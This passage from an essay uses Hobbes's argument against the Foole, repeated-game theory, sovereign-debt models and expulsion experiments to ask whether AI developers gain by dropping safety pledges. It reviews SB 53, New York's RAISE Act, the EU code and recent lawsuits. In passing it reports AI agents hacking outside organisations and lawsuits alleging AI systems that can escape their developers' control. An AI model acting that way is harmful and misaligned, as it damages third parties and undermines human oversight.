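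Karnofsky also says that the highest security standard is not currently possible. According to Hobbes, if a promise turns out to be impossible, the promiser still owes its value or, failing that, an "unfeigned endeavour" to do as much as he can. Anthropic's new list of safety goals, which it describes as "no hard commitments", could be evidence of such an endeavour. But impossibility does not excuse breaking the pause commitment, because a company that cannot build the safeguards can still pause.

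The promises AI developers made to the White House in 2023 and to governments at Seoul in 2024 at least had a second party, but it is hard to find anything the governments did in return.

One could argue that the US government performed first by holding off regulation. Hobbes says that people can show their consent to a contract by silence or by "forbearing an action", and the companies meant their 2023 commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, which suggests that the commitments were an alternative to regulation. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that President Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves and that Congress has stopped short of regulating the technology. On this view, a developer that enjoyed several years of freedom and then dropped its pledges has taken the benefit of the agreement without doing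 its part.

The objection is that the governments never agreed to hold off. For Hobbes, forbearance is a sign of a contract only if it "sufficiently argues the will of the contractor", and here it has simpler explanations. Trump favours rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China, and would probably have favoured it without any promises. The companies made their 2023 promises to his predecessor's administration, which called them a first step towards binding obligations, nearly the opposite of offering to leave the companies alone. Meanwhile, the European Union went ahead with regulation.

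California's legislators came closer to a bargain. In their 2025 law, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they note that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, and they built the law around those frameworks instead of writing their own standards. They may well have demanded less because the companies had promised more. But they also found voluntary reporting inadequate and made reporting compulsory, and it is hard to describe a new legal requirement as forbearance.

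The objection is stronger, at least on the public evidence. It would fail if a government were shown to have withdrawn a specific bill because a company made a safety promise. Without such a case, the commitments are only promises about the future, and the Foole can drop them without breaking a covenant.

A developer might still be unwise to break a pledge that is not a covenant. Hobbes's fourth law of nature, gratitude, requires anyone who receives a free gift to give the giver no "reasonable cause to repent him of his good will". If a government's forbearance was a gift, a developer that abandons its pledges gives the government a reason to end it. A friendly US administration also could not fully release the companies from their pledges at Seoul, because it can forgive only a promise made to the United States.

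Promises to staff and donors fit Hobbes's reply best. A donor who gives money because the founders promised to run a laboratory as a charity has already done his part, and so has a researcher who takes a job because the company promised to fund safety work. Each can release the company only from what it owes him. Hobbes also holds that an earlier covenant makes a later, conflicting one void, so founders who had promised donors a charity could not make a valid covenant with investors that broke that promise. The hard part is proving that the donor gave his money in exchange for the promise, because the founders can say it was a gift.

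**Duties in law or in a charter.** If a law fixes a duty, neither party needs to have performed first, because the state can compel performance. A charter is weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI's main company are both public benefit corporations, so their charters name a public purpose and their directors have to weigh it against profit. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies because they are incorporated there, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that duty. The public cannot, which puts it in the stranger's position and the shareholders in the master's.

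### What the laws compel

AGORA's text of SB 53 puts the heaviest duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each of these companies must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, such as how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft, but it sets its own thresholds and safeguards. Only California's attorney general can sue a company for not following its framework.

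In California, a developer may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that reasoned like the Foole would therefore amend its framework before doing anything the old version ruled out, and so would never be in breach.

Anthropic did not even need to do this for its pause commitment. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate, much thinner document to satisfy it. The law did not cover the more detailed promises in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher sees this as an effort to minimise commitments. A competent lawyer would also advise it, because the state can punish a company for failing to meet the commitments it published but not for publishing fewer.

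SB 53 may still apply to voluntary policies indirectly. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that claimed to follow a voluntary policy while secretly ignoring it could violate this rule. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations to the attorney general, which makes a breach harder to hide.

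Hobbes wanted the punishment for breaking a covenant to be "greater than the benefit they expect by the breach". SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, it would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The attorney general could allege many violations, but the maximum penalties for a hundred would total less than two days' revenue.

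New York's RAISE Act is similar but slightly tougher. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but they can change it if they publish their reasons within 30 days. Fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new state office can also write further rules. This power may matter most, because the office could use it to make frameworks harder to amend. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws could all disappear, because Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI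 laws they consider too burdensome.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Gallagher describes its obligations as similar to those in the American state laws, since signatories have to write a safety framework and follow it. Williams and Freund point out that the code's safety chapter spells out what the EU's AI Act already requires, so a company that refuses to sign still has the underlying duty. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, which is much closer to the kind of penalty Hobbes had in mind. The EU has only begun to use its powers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to a report that the EU's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information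 after their AI agents hacked outside organisations, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied.

### What the courts have done

The most important case about a promise so far is Musk v. OpenAI. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, gave it $38 million while it was a nonprofit. He sued in 2024, claiming that it had broken a charitable trust by turning itself into a profit-making company. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for the defence, answered that Musk had attached no conditions to the money and so "does not have a charitable trust to enforce" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). In Hobbes's terms, the two sides disagreed about whether Musk had made a covenant with OpenAI or given it a gift.

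The court did not decide which it was. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue (Fortune, 2026). The jury thought he knew what OpenAI was doing before August 5, 2021, three years before he filed (Swift and Miller, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

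The case is therefore poor evidence about whether OpenAI kept its word, but better evidence that a power to compel can expire. Hobbes does not list the passage of time among the ways to be freed from a covenant, so on his account OpenAI would still owe whatever it owed in 2021. The time limit also favours an organisation that changes gradually, because a donor has to work out which step was the breach and may lose his claim if he waits to be sure. According to the Daily Journal, Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017, OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, and Musk argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its cap on profits.

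Musk asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's own nonprofit foundation. He was like the master in Hobbes's example, who orders his servant to give money to a stranger.

Several states have sued OpenAI over what it told the public, a claim that doesn't require them to prove a covenant. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued under a law against deceptive trade practices, alleging that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT. California's attorney general followed on November 16, 2026. In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. If these suits succeed, they will make it riskier for a company to advertise a safeguard it doesn't have, but they would do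 less to stop a company from openly giving one up.

Litigation can have effects before a court rules. In September Florida filed a motion for an order that would let OpenAI build new models only if outsiders supervised the work. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, and that a spokesperson said it would not resume until it had more safeguards. If the motion was the reason, fear of a court led OpenAI to pause, as a pause commitment is supposed to.

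On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens with the companies' own warnings about catastrophe and with incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny reports that the plaintiffs allege a public nuisance, and it lists five practices they call unlawful. These include deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, but not breaking a promise. No court had ruled by November 13, when Bot Mutiny wrote about the case.

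Hobbes would say that the companies made no covenant with the nonprofits suing on the strangers' behalf, but the nonprofits do not allege one. Their argument is closer to his remark about robbery, that some harms wrong the whole commonwealth regardless of what anyone promised. If they win, the developers will have a legal duty that they cannot amend, but we would learn little about whether their earlier pledges bound them.

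A court might also find some safety covenants illegal. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact* (Tanaka, 2026) reports that four subscribers brought a federal suit in September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies had unlawfully agreed to slow down AI progress. The suit is awkward for the developers because they say they cannot slow down alone.

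### What the Foole could drop

By Hobbes's tests, a developer who reasoned like the Foole could abandon most of the famous safety pledges without breaking a covenant. It could amend its safety framework and publish its reasons, and it could let its promises to governments lapse unless a government had given something up in return. But it would break a covenant if it kept a donor's money or a researcher's work and withheld what it had promised in return, or if it ignored a framework that the law requires it to follow.

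This limits what the developers' later fortunes can show about Hobbes's reply. If a company received nothing in return for a framework, then amends it and keeps all its partners, Hobbes is not proved wrong, because his reply does not cover that case. The fairest tests are promises made in return for money or work, but their terms are also the hardest for outsiders to establish.

Partners deciding whom to trust need not care whether a pledge was a covenant. An investor who sees a company withdraw a free promise may reasonably wonder whether it will keep its promises to him. But he also has a contract, unlike the people the pause commitment was meant to protect.

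## Repeated-game models of when breaking a promise pays

If an investor stops trusting a company, the company loses whatever it would have gained from him later. Hobbes thinks losses like this outweigh anything someone gains today by breaking a promise, but he gives no way of measuring the losses or the gains. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can work out how much future business has to be at stake before breaking a promise stops being profitable.

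### One covenant or many

*The Invisible Foole* (Vanderschraaf 2009) represents a covenant as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by not performing, whatever the other does, although both do better if both perform than if neither does. If both perform, each gets 1. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one performs, he loses l and the other gets 1 + g, where g is the extra gain from exploiting him.

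If the two will never deal with anyone again, the Foole is right. Cheating yields 1 + g instead of 1 if the partner performs, and 0 instead of a loss if the partner cheats. The parties in this game choose at the same time, unlike Hume's farmers, but Vanderschraaf says that similar results hold when one goes first.

Hobbes and Hume think the Foole's mistake is to treat one covenant as the only one that matters to him. Vanderschraaf finds the same strategy in both writers and calls it the Humean strategy, because Hume describes the penalty more clearly. Under this strategy, you perform with anyone innocent and refuse to perform with anyone guilty. A person becomes guilty by breaking a covenant that the other party is keeping.

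Suppose all the Foole's neighbours follow this strategy and he expects to make m covenants, counting the present one. If he keeps them all, he gets 1 from each, or m in total. If he breaks the present one, he gets 1 + g from it and nothing afterwards, because nobody will perform for him again. So he does better by keeping his covenants if m is greater than 1 + g.

People rarely know how many covenants they have ahead of them. Let d be the probability, after each covenant, that there will be another. The expected number is then 1/(1 − d), and the Foole does better by keeping faith when d is greater than g/(1 + g), where g is the extra he can gain by cheating. If g is 3, d has to be above 0.75, which means he expects more than four covenants. If g is 9, d has to be above 0.9.

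Someone who cannot always find a partner needs a longer future for honesty to be in their interest. *Covenants and reputations* (Vanderschraaf 2007) allows for this. If a person with g = 3 finds a partner only half the time, d must be at least 0.875 before the paper's result guarantees that honesty is the better choice.

In Hobbes's account the outcast dies, whereas in Vanderschraaf's game he gets a payoff of 0, the same as he would get by working alone. The game is therefore a worse model of the state of nature than Hobbes's account, but a better model of a company.

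### When only some partners leave

The threshold of g/(1 + g) applies when everyone refuses to deal with the promise-breaker. An AI developer that drops a pledge is more likely to lose only some of its partners. Vanderschraaf does not work out this case, but his payoffs extend to it easily.

Suppose that a share q of the breaker's future partners refuse to deal with him and the rest cooperate as before. He can expect d/(1 − d) more covenants after the present one. By breaking faith he gains g now and loses a share q of those later covenants, so he does better to keep faith when q is greater than g(1 − d)/d. With g = 3 and d = 0.9, he expects nine more covenants, and breaking faith leaves him worse off only if he loses more than three of them (one third). The table gives this threshold for some other values of g and d.

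| Extra gain from the breach (g) | d = 0.75 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 11% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| 6 | Breaking faith pays even if everyone refuses | 67% | 32% |

The same formula follows from a result Vanderschraaf proved about detection, where q is the chance that the whole community finds out about a breach and shuns the breaker. A one-in-three chance of losing every partner is, on average, the same loss as certainly losing a third of them. A company might still prefer the certain loss, since it could recover from losing a third. If detection and exclusion are both uncertain, the two chances multiply. A breaker with an even chance of escaping notice would have to lose two thirds of his partners when caught, instead of one third, for the average loss to stay the same.

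A breach can also make the remaining partners more valuable. A developer that drops an expensive safeguard may release a better model sooner and so earn more from the investors and customers who stay. Suppose each remaining partnership becomes worth 1.5 times as much, with g = 3 and d = 0.9 as before. An honest developer can expect future covenants worth 9 in total. A dishonest one gains 3 now, so it comes out behind only if its future covenants are worth less than 6, which happens when more than five ninths of its partners leave. Even with no immediate gain, it would come out behind only if more than a third of them left.

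This adjustment probably matters more for AI developers than the size of g, because the main attraction of dropping a costly pledge is to become a stronger company rather than to make a one-time gain. But a breach can also make the remaining partnerships less valuable, because the partners who stay may ask for security or better terms. If each partnership falls to 0.8 of its old value, the breaker will regret the breach once more than a sixth of its partners have left.

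A developer might cope with losing thousands of subscribers more easily than with losing its only supplier of advanced chips, but the analysis so far treats partners as interchangeable. q is therefore better understood as a share of the value of the developer's partnerships than as a share of the number of its partners.

The algebra can show that Hobbes's reply is valid when the breaker has a long enough future and enough people find out and refuse to deal with him, but not that any actual breaker is in this position. Nobody has measured g or d for an AI developer, and the numbers here are only examples.

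### When the end is in sight

These results assume that every covenant might be followed by another. Kavka, and later the philosopher Brian Skyrms, attacked this assumption, and Vanderschraaf sets out their argument. If everyone knows that nobody will live to make a millionth covenant, two people who somehow reached the last possible one would have no later covenants to lose by cheating, so both would cheat. In the covenant before that, they would know that they were going to cheat next time whatever they did now, so they would cheat then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier covenant, back to the first. It seems to show that rational people with a known limit on their covenants should never keep any of them.

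The argument requires each player to know that the limit exists and that the other is rational, to know that the other knows this, and so on. Even a player who has seen her partner cooperate every time must still be sure that he will cheat next time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. The economist David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a little doubt can be enough to change the result. If players think their partner might be someone who simply returns like for like, they can rationally cooperate until near the end. The encyclopedia reports that people behave much the same in long games whether or not they know the length, except in the last few rounds.

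A distant limit therefore does little damage to Hobbes's argument, but a near one is more serious. A developer may believe that it will soon build AI so capable that it no longer needs investors, customers or most of its staff. In effect, it expects a last round, even if it does not know when that will be. If it thinks there is a 30% chance of building such AI before its next covenant, d is at most 0.7. With g = 3, breaking its promise then pays even if every partner would refuse to deal with it again.

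The developer's partners can make the same calculation. An investor who hears that a company expects to outgrow its investors has reason to worry long before it does, and if he leaves early, the company has even less to lose by breaking its word. Hobbes would answer, as he did about the rebel, that the developer cannot reasonably expect to succeed. This is a good answer if the developer is overconfident, but it should not reassure the partners, because an overconfident developer acts on the value of d it believes in.

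A decisive lead would end the game and also bring a prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models this as a game between two players acting as rival companies. In each round, each player chooses safe development, which moves them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps. Two safe players get 1 each for the round, and two unsafe players get 2 each. If they choose differently, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a one-in-five chance of stopping after each round. Whoever is ahead when it stops wins a prize of 100 but risks a setback. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the race to more than two companies. Its players never know when the race will stop, so they cannot save their unsafe choices for the last round.

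After the fifth round, the chance of another is 0.8. That would be enough to keep a Foole honest in Vanderschraaf's game with g = 3, but cooperation is much harder to sustain in the race. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and nine rounds of mutual safety give each player only 9, while the prize is 100. A player also cannot punish an unsafe rival by becoming unsafe too, because two unsafe players earn more per round than two safe ones. In Vanderschraaf's game, by contrast, people fear refusal because they are worse off when nobody performs.

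If AI development resembles this race, developers cannot hold one another to their safety promises by threatening to break their own. Restraint would have to come from the risk of a setback or from people outside the race, such as investors and governments.

### What everyone else is doing

Even when the future is long and has no known end, whether the Foole gains by breaking a promise depends on how his neighbours behave. Strategies are in equilibrium when nobody can do better by changing only his own. If d is high enough, it is an equilibrium for everyone to follow the Humean strategy. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to always cheat, because anyone who keeps a promise among cheats only loses by it.

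The folk theorems show that a long repeated game has a vast range of equilibria, from complete cooperation to none. John Nash proved the first of these theorems in 1950. They are called folk theorems because game theorists discussed some of them for years before anyone published a proof. Vanderschraaf reports that Skyrms concluded that the repeated-game argument shows only that a self-interested person can have reason to keep his covenants, whereas Hobbes was trying to show that he always does.

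People may be able to escape from universal cheating fairly easily if they meet often enough, according to a model by the economist Robert Sugden. *Co-operation and limited rationality*, a book chapter published by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, describes the model. Suppose you lose 1 by helping someone, he gains 2, and the two of you will meet fifty times on average. Helping first is then worthwhile even if there is only about a 2% chance that he is the sort of person who returns help. By the same arithmetic, the chance has to be at least a third if you expect to meet only four times.

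Equilibria in which people tolerate some cheating are a bigger problem for Hobbes. Suppose a powerful party breaks one covenant in ten with a weaker partner who always performs. If g is 3 and the partner loses 4 each time he is cheated, the powerful party averages 1.3 per covenant and the partner 0.5. The partner would prefer better treatment, but he would get less than 0.5 by walking away. Vanderschraaf describes equilibria like this, in which victims do not punish an occasional breach because punishing it would leave them worse off than tolerating it. Such a partner keeps dealing with someone he knows breaks covenants, without making the error that Hobbes supposed.

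The Foole would do best among people who perform unconditionally, because he could cheat them every time, but he cannot identify them. While everyone keeps their promises, people who would never punish a breach behave like people who would, and the first person to cheat finds out which they are. Similarly, before any AI developer had gone back on a safety pledge, none could be sure how its investors or customers would react. A developer that broke a pledge and lost none of them would have shown the others that doing so was commercially safe. Hobbes's successful rebel sets a similar example, but he has to fear his imitators, whereas a developer may only have to compete with them.

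### Forgiving people who make amends

The Humean strategy is too harsh to last among people who make mistakes. Someone who accidentally breaks one covenant in a hundred has about a 63% chance of becoming guilty within his first hundred covenants. Eventually everybody would be guilty, so nobody would keep a covenant with anybody.

Sugden's strategy avoids this by letting people recover their good standing. Under the simplest version, T1, you cooperate unless you are in good standing and your partner is not. If you break a promise, you lose your standing and regain it by cooperating once, while your partner is free not to cooperate in return. Under T2 you have to do this twice, and so on. Vanderschraaf reports Sugden's proof that if d is high enough, a community can sustain any of these strategies, and that they give people the same expected payoff as the Humean strategy.

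According to the FAO chapter, the loss a breaker must take to recover good standing has to be large enough to deter deliberate cheating, but not so large that he gives up his good standing and goes on cheating. With g = 3 and d = 0.9, he must lose more than about 2.3 in the round in which he makes amends. Otherwise he could cheat, make amends and still gain overall. If he would lose more than 9, the loss exceeds the value of all the cooperation he can expect to regain by making amends.

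Sugden's strategy is closer to Hobbes's advice than the Humean strategy is, since Hobbes tells people to pardon those who repent. It is also stricter than listening to a breaker's reasons, because an explanation takes almost no effort and so would not restore anyone's standing under T1. A developer that had broken a covenant would have to make a large sacrifice for the people it let down while they owed it nothing in return.

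The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that evolution would not reliably preserve a strategy like T1. In a community where everyone follows it, people who cooperate unconditionally do just as well, so nothing stops them from becoming more common. Once there are enough of them, a Foole can prosper. Sugden proved that if everyone occasionally makes mistakes, T1 is the only best response to other people who follow it, which partly answers the objection. Someone who cooperates unconditionally then does worse, because he never collects what people in bad standing owe him.

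### Breaches that nobody can prove

Anyone following the Humean strategy or Sugden's has to know who is guilty, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma the only way to punish someone is to fail to perform yourself. An onlooker may not be able to tell a breach from a punishment for an earlier one, so the innocent can look guilty. Vanderschraaf therefore adds a third option, refusing to enter the covenant, which gives both parties a payoff of 0. With this option available, anyone who makes a covenant and then cheats is always in the wrong. A developer that distrusts its rivals can likewise decline to make a safety pledge, which creates much less confusion than making one, breaking it, and saying that its rivals broke theirs first.

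Gossip helps only if people tell the truth. Gaylord and D'Andria simulated a community on a grid of 2,500 squares, 70% of them occupied, half by Humeans and half by Fooles. The people moved around at random, made covenants when they met and exchanged blacklists of those who had cheated them. The Fooles always cheated but never lied, and ended up far behind the Humeans. Vanderschraaf reran the simulation with Fooles who cheated only one time in three and put their victims' names on their own blacklists. Humeans who saw these lists shunned the victims, and the Fooles did better than the Humeans throughout.

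The Fooles' success also depended on how many of them there were. When three quarters of the community were Humeans, the lying Fooles led at first but the Humeans overtook them. When three quarters were Fooles, the Humeans lost ground steadily. Vanderschraaf concludes that reputation works when some institution reliably tells everyone who is guilty, and that gossip alone may not be enough. Credit bureaus do this for lenders. METR's collection of old safety frameworks partly does this for AI developers, but it does not identify which changes were breaches.

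Vanderschraaf's *Invisible Foole* is a harder case. In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible, kills the king and takes the throne. The Invisible Foole's ring also lets him impersonate other people, so he can make a covenant as somebody else, break it and leave that person to take the blame. He doesn't believe in God or in the corruption of his soul, so only losing other people's cooperation could deter him.

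Vanderschraaf offers two replies. The first is that the ring might stop working. The Invisible Foole then does better to keep his promises if the chance of being caught in any period is high enough and the community, though it forgives ordinary promise-breakers, never forgives anyone caught using a ring. The second reply applies even if nobody can ever catch him. Each person he cheats may lose patience and stop keeping promises to anyone. Their partners may then do the same, until cooperation collapses and he has nobody left to exploit. Vanderschraaf considers both replies inconclusive because people might not be so unforgiving.

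A developer that secretly ignored a safety pledge would have trouble hiding it, because its employees would know and could leave or talk. If governments learned that some developer was faking its safety tests, but not which one, they might also stop trusting any developer. But in Vanderschraaf's model, the people the Foole cheats at least know that someone has cheated them. If a company skips a test and nothing goes wrong, the public may never learn that it was put at risk.

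### Partners who lose by leaving

When someone who has broken a covenant still has something to offer, each of his partners would rather leave the punishing to someone else. Vanderschraaf deals with this by extending guilt to anyone who performs in a covenant with a guilty person. Suppose a covenant with a known breaker would gain you 1, the same as an ordinary covenant, but everyone would then shun you. With d = 0.9, you would lose later covenants worth 9, so you would refuse unless the breaker could offer you more than 9.

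This could sustain the Humean strategy among villagers or merchants who all know one another, but it is harder to imagine among investors. If a fund that disapproves of a developer sells its shares, somebody else buys them, and other people would then have to refuse to deal with the buyer. They would need to know who the buyer was and agree that the developer had broken a covenant. If they disagreed, they might punish the wrong party. In one of Vanderschraaf's models, a man whose partner has secretly cheated him keeps cooperating with the cheat, because if he alone refused, the others might hear that he was the guilty one.

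### Living on what one already has

Economists have studied a promise-breaker who, unlike Hobbes's outcast, has savings and a bank, namely a country that defaults on its foreign debts. Foreign lenders usually cannot seize much from a government that refuses to pay. One explanation of why governments pay anyway was that a defaulter would be unable to borrow again. Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, argued that this threat is not enough to make governments repay.

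A country borrows abroad largely to protect itself against bad years. At some point its debt reaches the most that lenders will allow, relative to its expected future income. It can then default and spend the money for its next payment on foreign assets and insurance contracts. The sellers do not need to trust the country because it pays them in advance, and courts in their own countries make them honor the contracts. Bulow and Rogoff prove that this gives the country at least as much protection as its loans would, with money left over. Lenders can foresee this, so they will not lend on reputation alone. They need some direct power over the borrower, such as the ability to seize its assets abroad or obstruct its trade.

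Bulow and Rogoff also cite historical studies finding that countries' access to credit did not seem to depend on whether they had repaid in the past, although defaulters typically had to settle their old debts before anyone would lend to them again. They add that lenders would struggle to coordinate a boycott, since each needs to know how long the others will refuse to lend.

Some AI developers are like the country with savings. Google can pay for AI research out of its advertising profits, and a supplier paid in advance has little reason to care whether Google keeps its safety pledges. A younger company that spends more than it earns depends on investors who give it money now in return for a share of later profits, so they have to trust it. Researchers who turn down other jobs to join either kind of company have to trust it too. So Bulow and Rogoff's argument weakens Hobbes's reply most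 for the richest developers.

Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, accept that a good record of repaying loans cannot support lending by itself. But a default may damage a country's other relationships too. In their model, a government that defaults also loses the trust of the people who work for it. Reputation can then support a large amount of debt without direct sanctions, if the other relationship is valuable enough and its benefits last.

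Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, call a reputation partial if bad behaviour in one kind of relationship affects trust only there, and general if it affects trust everywhere. Hobbes assumes that reputations are general, so that a man who deceives one confederate alarms the rest. An AI developer's safety reputation may well be partial. An investor can believe that a company will break its promises to protect the public and still expect it to pay its shareholders, whose claims a court will enforce. If every partner thought this way, q would be zero, and the developer would lose nothing by breaking its word, however long it expected to need its partners.

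## Experiments and field studies of excluding promise-breakers

A promise-breaker can wrong strangers and keep his partners if those partners judge him only by how he treats them. Economists have looked for evidence on this in games where students vote one another out, in the letters of medieval merchants and in the share prices of companies that lied or polluted. Few of these studies involve what Hobbes would call a covenant, but they show when people stop dealing with someone who has let others down, which theorists have to assume in repeated-game models.

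### Voting people out

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (2005), Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman had groups of sixteen Brown University students play a game for fifteen periods. Each period, every student received ten experimental dollars and decided how much to put into a common fund. Each dollar in the fund paid 20 cents to every member, or $3.20 in all, so the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything. But contributing a dollar returned only 20 cents to the student who gave it, so each student earned more by keeping the money.

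When the students had no way to punish free-riders, they contributed 67% of their money in the first period and 8% in the last. In a second version, they could vote after every period but the last to expel members from the group. If at least half the group voted against someone, he spent the rest of the game in another group, where he received only five dollars a period and soon found that hardly anyone contributed. With this threat, contributions started at 83% and had reached almost 98% by the twelfth period. In the groups that played this version twice, every remaining member contributed everything from the tenth to the thirteenth period of the second game.

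The payoffs show why the threat worked on people who believed it. If everyone else contributes fully, a student who keeps his ten dollars earns 40 that period instead of 32, a gain of 8. If the group then expels him and nobody in his new group contributes, he earns 5 instead of 32 in each later period, a loss of 27 each time. Even with only one more period of cooperation to come, he should contribute if he thinks the chance of expulsion is above about 30%.

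The groups rarely had to carry out the threat of expulsion. Those that had first played without expulsion expelled an average of 4.5 members. Those that started with expulsion expelled an average of 2.25 in their first game and 1.25 in their second. Everyone expelled was among the lowest contributors at the time. Most low contributors who saw a few votes against them responded by giving more.

Each successful vote to expel someone cost the voter 25 experimental cents, about one real cent, and the group also lost whatever the expelled member would have gone on contributing. On average, that member had just put in about six dollars, which was worth $1.20 a period to each of the others. Cinyabuguma and colleagues designed the game so that if all the players cared only about money, and all knew this, no one would vote to expel anyone. The students expelled people anyway, presumably because free-riders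 annoyed them. This supports Hobbes's premise that people exclude those who let them down, but not his reason, which is that they would misjudge their own interests by keeping such a person.

A group of sixteen can easily spare a member, so Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005), in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, made exclusion more expensive by using groups of six at Bonn University. If all six contributed everything, each earned 36 tokens a period. After one expulsion, full cooperation earned each remaining member at most 30. The expelled student still received ten tokens a period but took no further part.

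The students expelled one another more readily than in the larger groups. Over ten periods, sixteen groups expelled 33 of their 96 members, with nearly half of the expulsions in the first two periods. After a few periods, the remaining members were contributing over 80% of their tokens. The average was about 70% even with expelled members counted as contributing nothing, whereas contributions fell sharply in games without expulsion. Groups also earned more overall with expulsion than without it, despite losing members, although this difference was significant only at the 7% level when group averages were compared. In the published version, Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2010) report that the threat of expulsion raised contributions significantly except in the first and last periods.

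Cooperation broke down at the end in both experiments. In the Brown experiment, contributions fell steeply in the fifteenth period, when no vote would follow. Cinyabuguma and colleagues call this the "dark side" of expulsion, because people had contributed from fear and had not learned to trust one another. Still, the students knew from the start when the game would end and cooperated almost until then, which is much more cooperation than backward induction would predict.

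A threat that people can use only once may also need a second threat to back it up. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, players could expel others only once, after the fifth of fifteen rounds. In one version, they could vote again after the tenth round, this time on whether to punish the remaining players, and the prospect of this second vote raised contributions before it took place.

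The effects of readmitting an excluded member are less predictable. Solda and Villeval found that cooperation after readmission depended on how long the member had been excluded and on what people thought the others had intended by punishing. In Sugden's model, a promise-breaker regains his standing by making a sacrifice, and everyone then cooperates as before, but real people seem to hold grudges, including against those who excluded them.

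These experiments are clear evidence that people will pay something to exclude a free-rider. But the sums were tiny, and the players could see exactly what everyone had contributed. The players had also made no promises, so those they expelled were free-riders, not promise-breakers. And an expelled student could not join a rival group that wanted him, whereas a company that loses one investor may find another.

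### Promises that nobody could enforce

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied promises in a game that gave people no selfish reason to keep them. Two strangers, A and B, played once and anonymously. A could stay out, and each would receive $5, or go in and let B choose what happened next. B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling always paid B $10. It paid A $12 unless the die came up one, in which case A got nothing. So if A ended up with nothing, A could not tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a one.

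The Foole would take the $14, whatever he had said beforehand. Without communication, 44% of the Bs chose to roll, compared with 67% when Bs could first send a written message. In another version, where staying out paid $7 each, messages from B raised the figure from 25% to 49%. Messages from A to B made no significant difference, so communication alone was not enough to make more Bs roll.

Many of the Bs used their messages to promise that they would roll. Across the two versions, 79% of those who promised rolled, compared with 33% of those who could have sent a promise but didn't. This gap probably overstates the effect of promising, because people who already meant to roll had more reason to say so. In a fairer comparison, 57% of all the Bs who could send a message rolled, compared with 34% of those who could not, which is still a large effect given that nothing enforced the promises.

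Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by what they call guilt aversion. People dislike letting others down, and a promise raises the other person's expectations, so breaking it feels worse. Bs who thought that A expected them to roll were indeed more likely to roll. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, contrasts this explanation with the possibility that people care about keeping an agreement for its own sake. The difference matters when someone can lower other people's expectations before breaking a promise. Doing so would reduce his guilt if it comes from disappointing them, but not if it comes from breaking the agreement itself.

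*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure to test whether the students were only trying to look good to the experimenters. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

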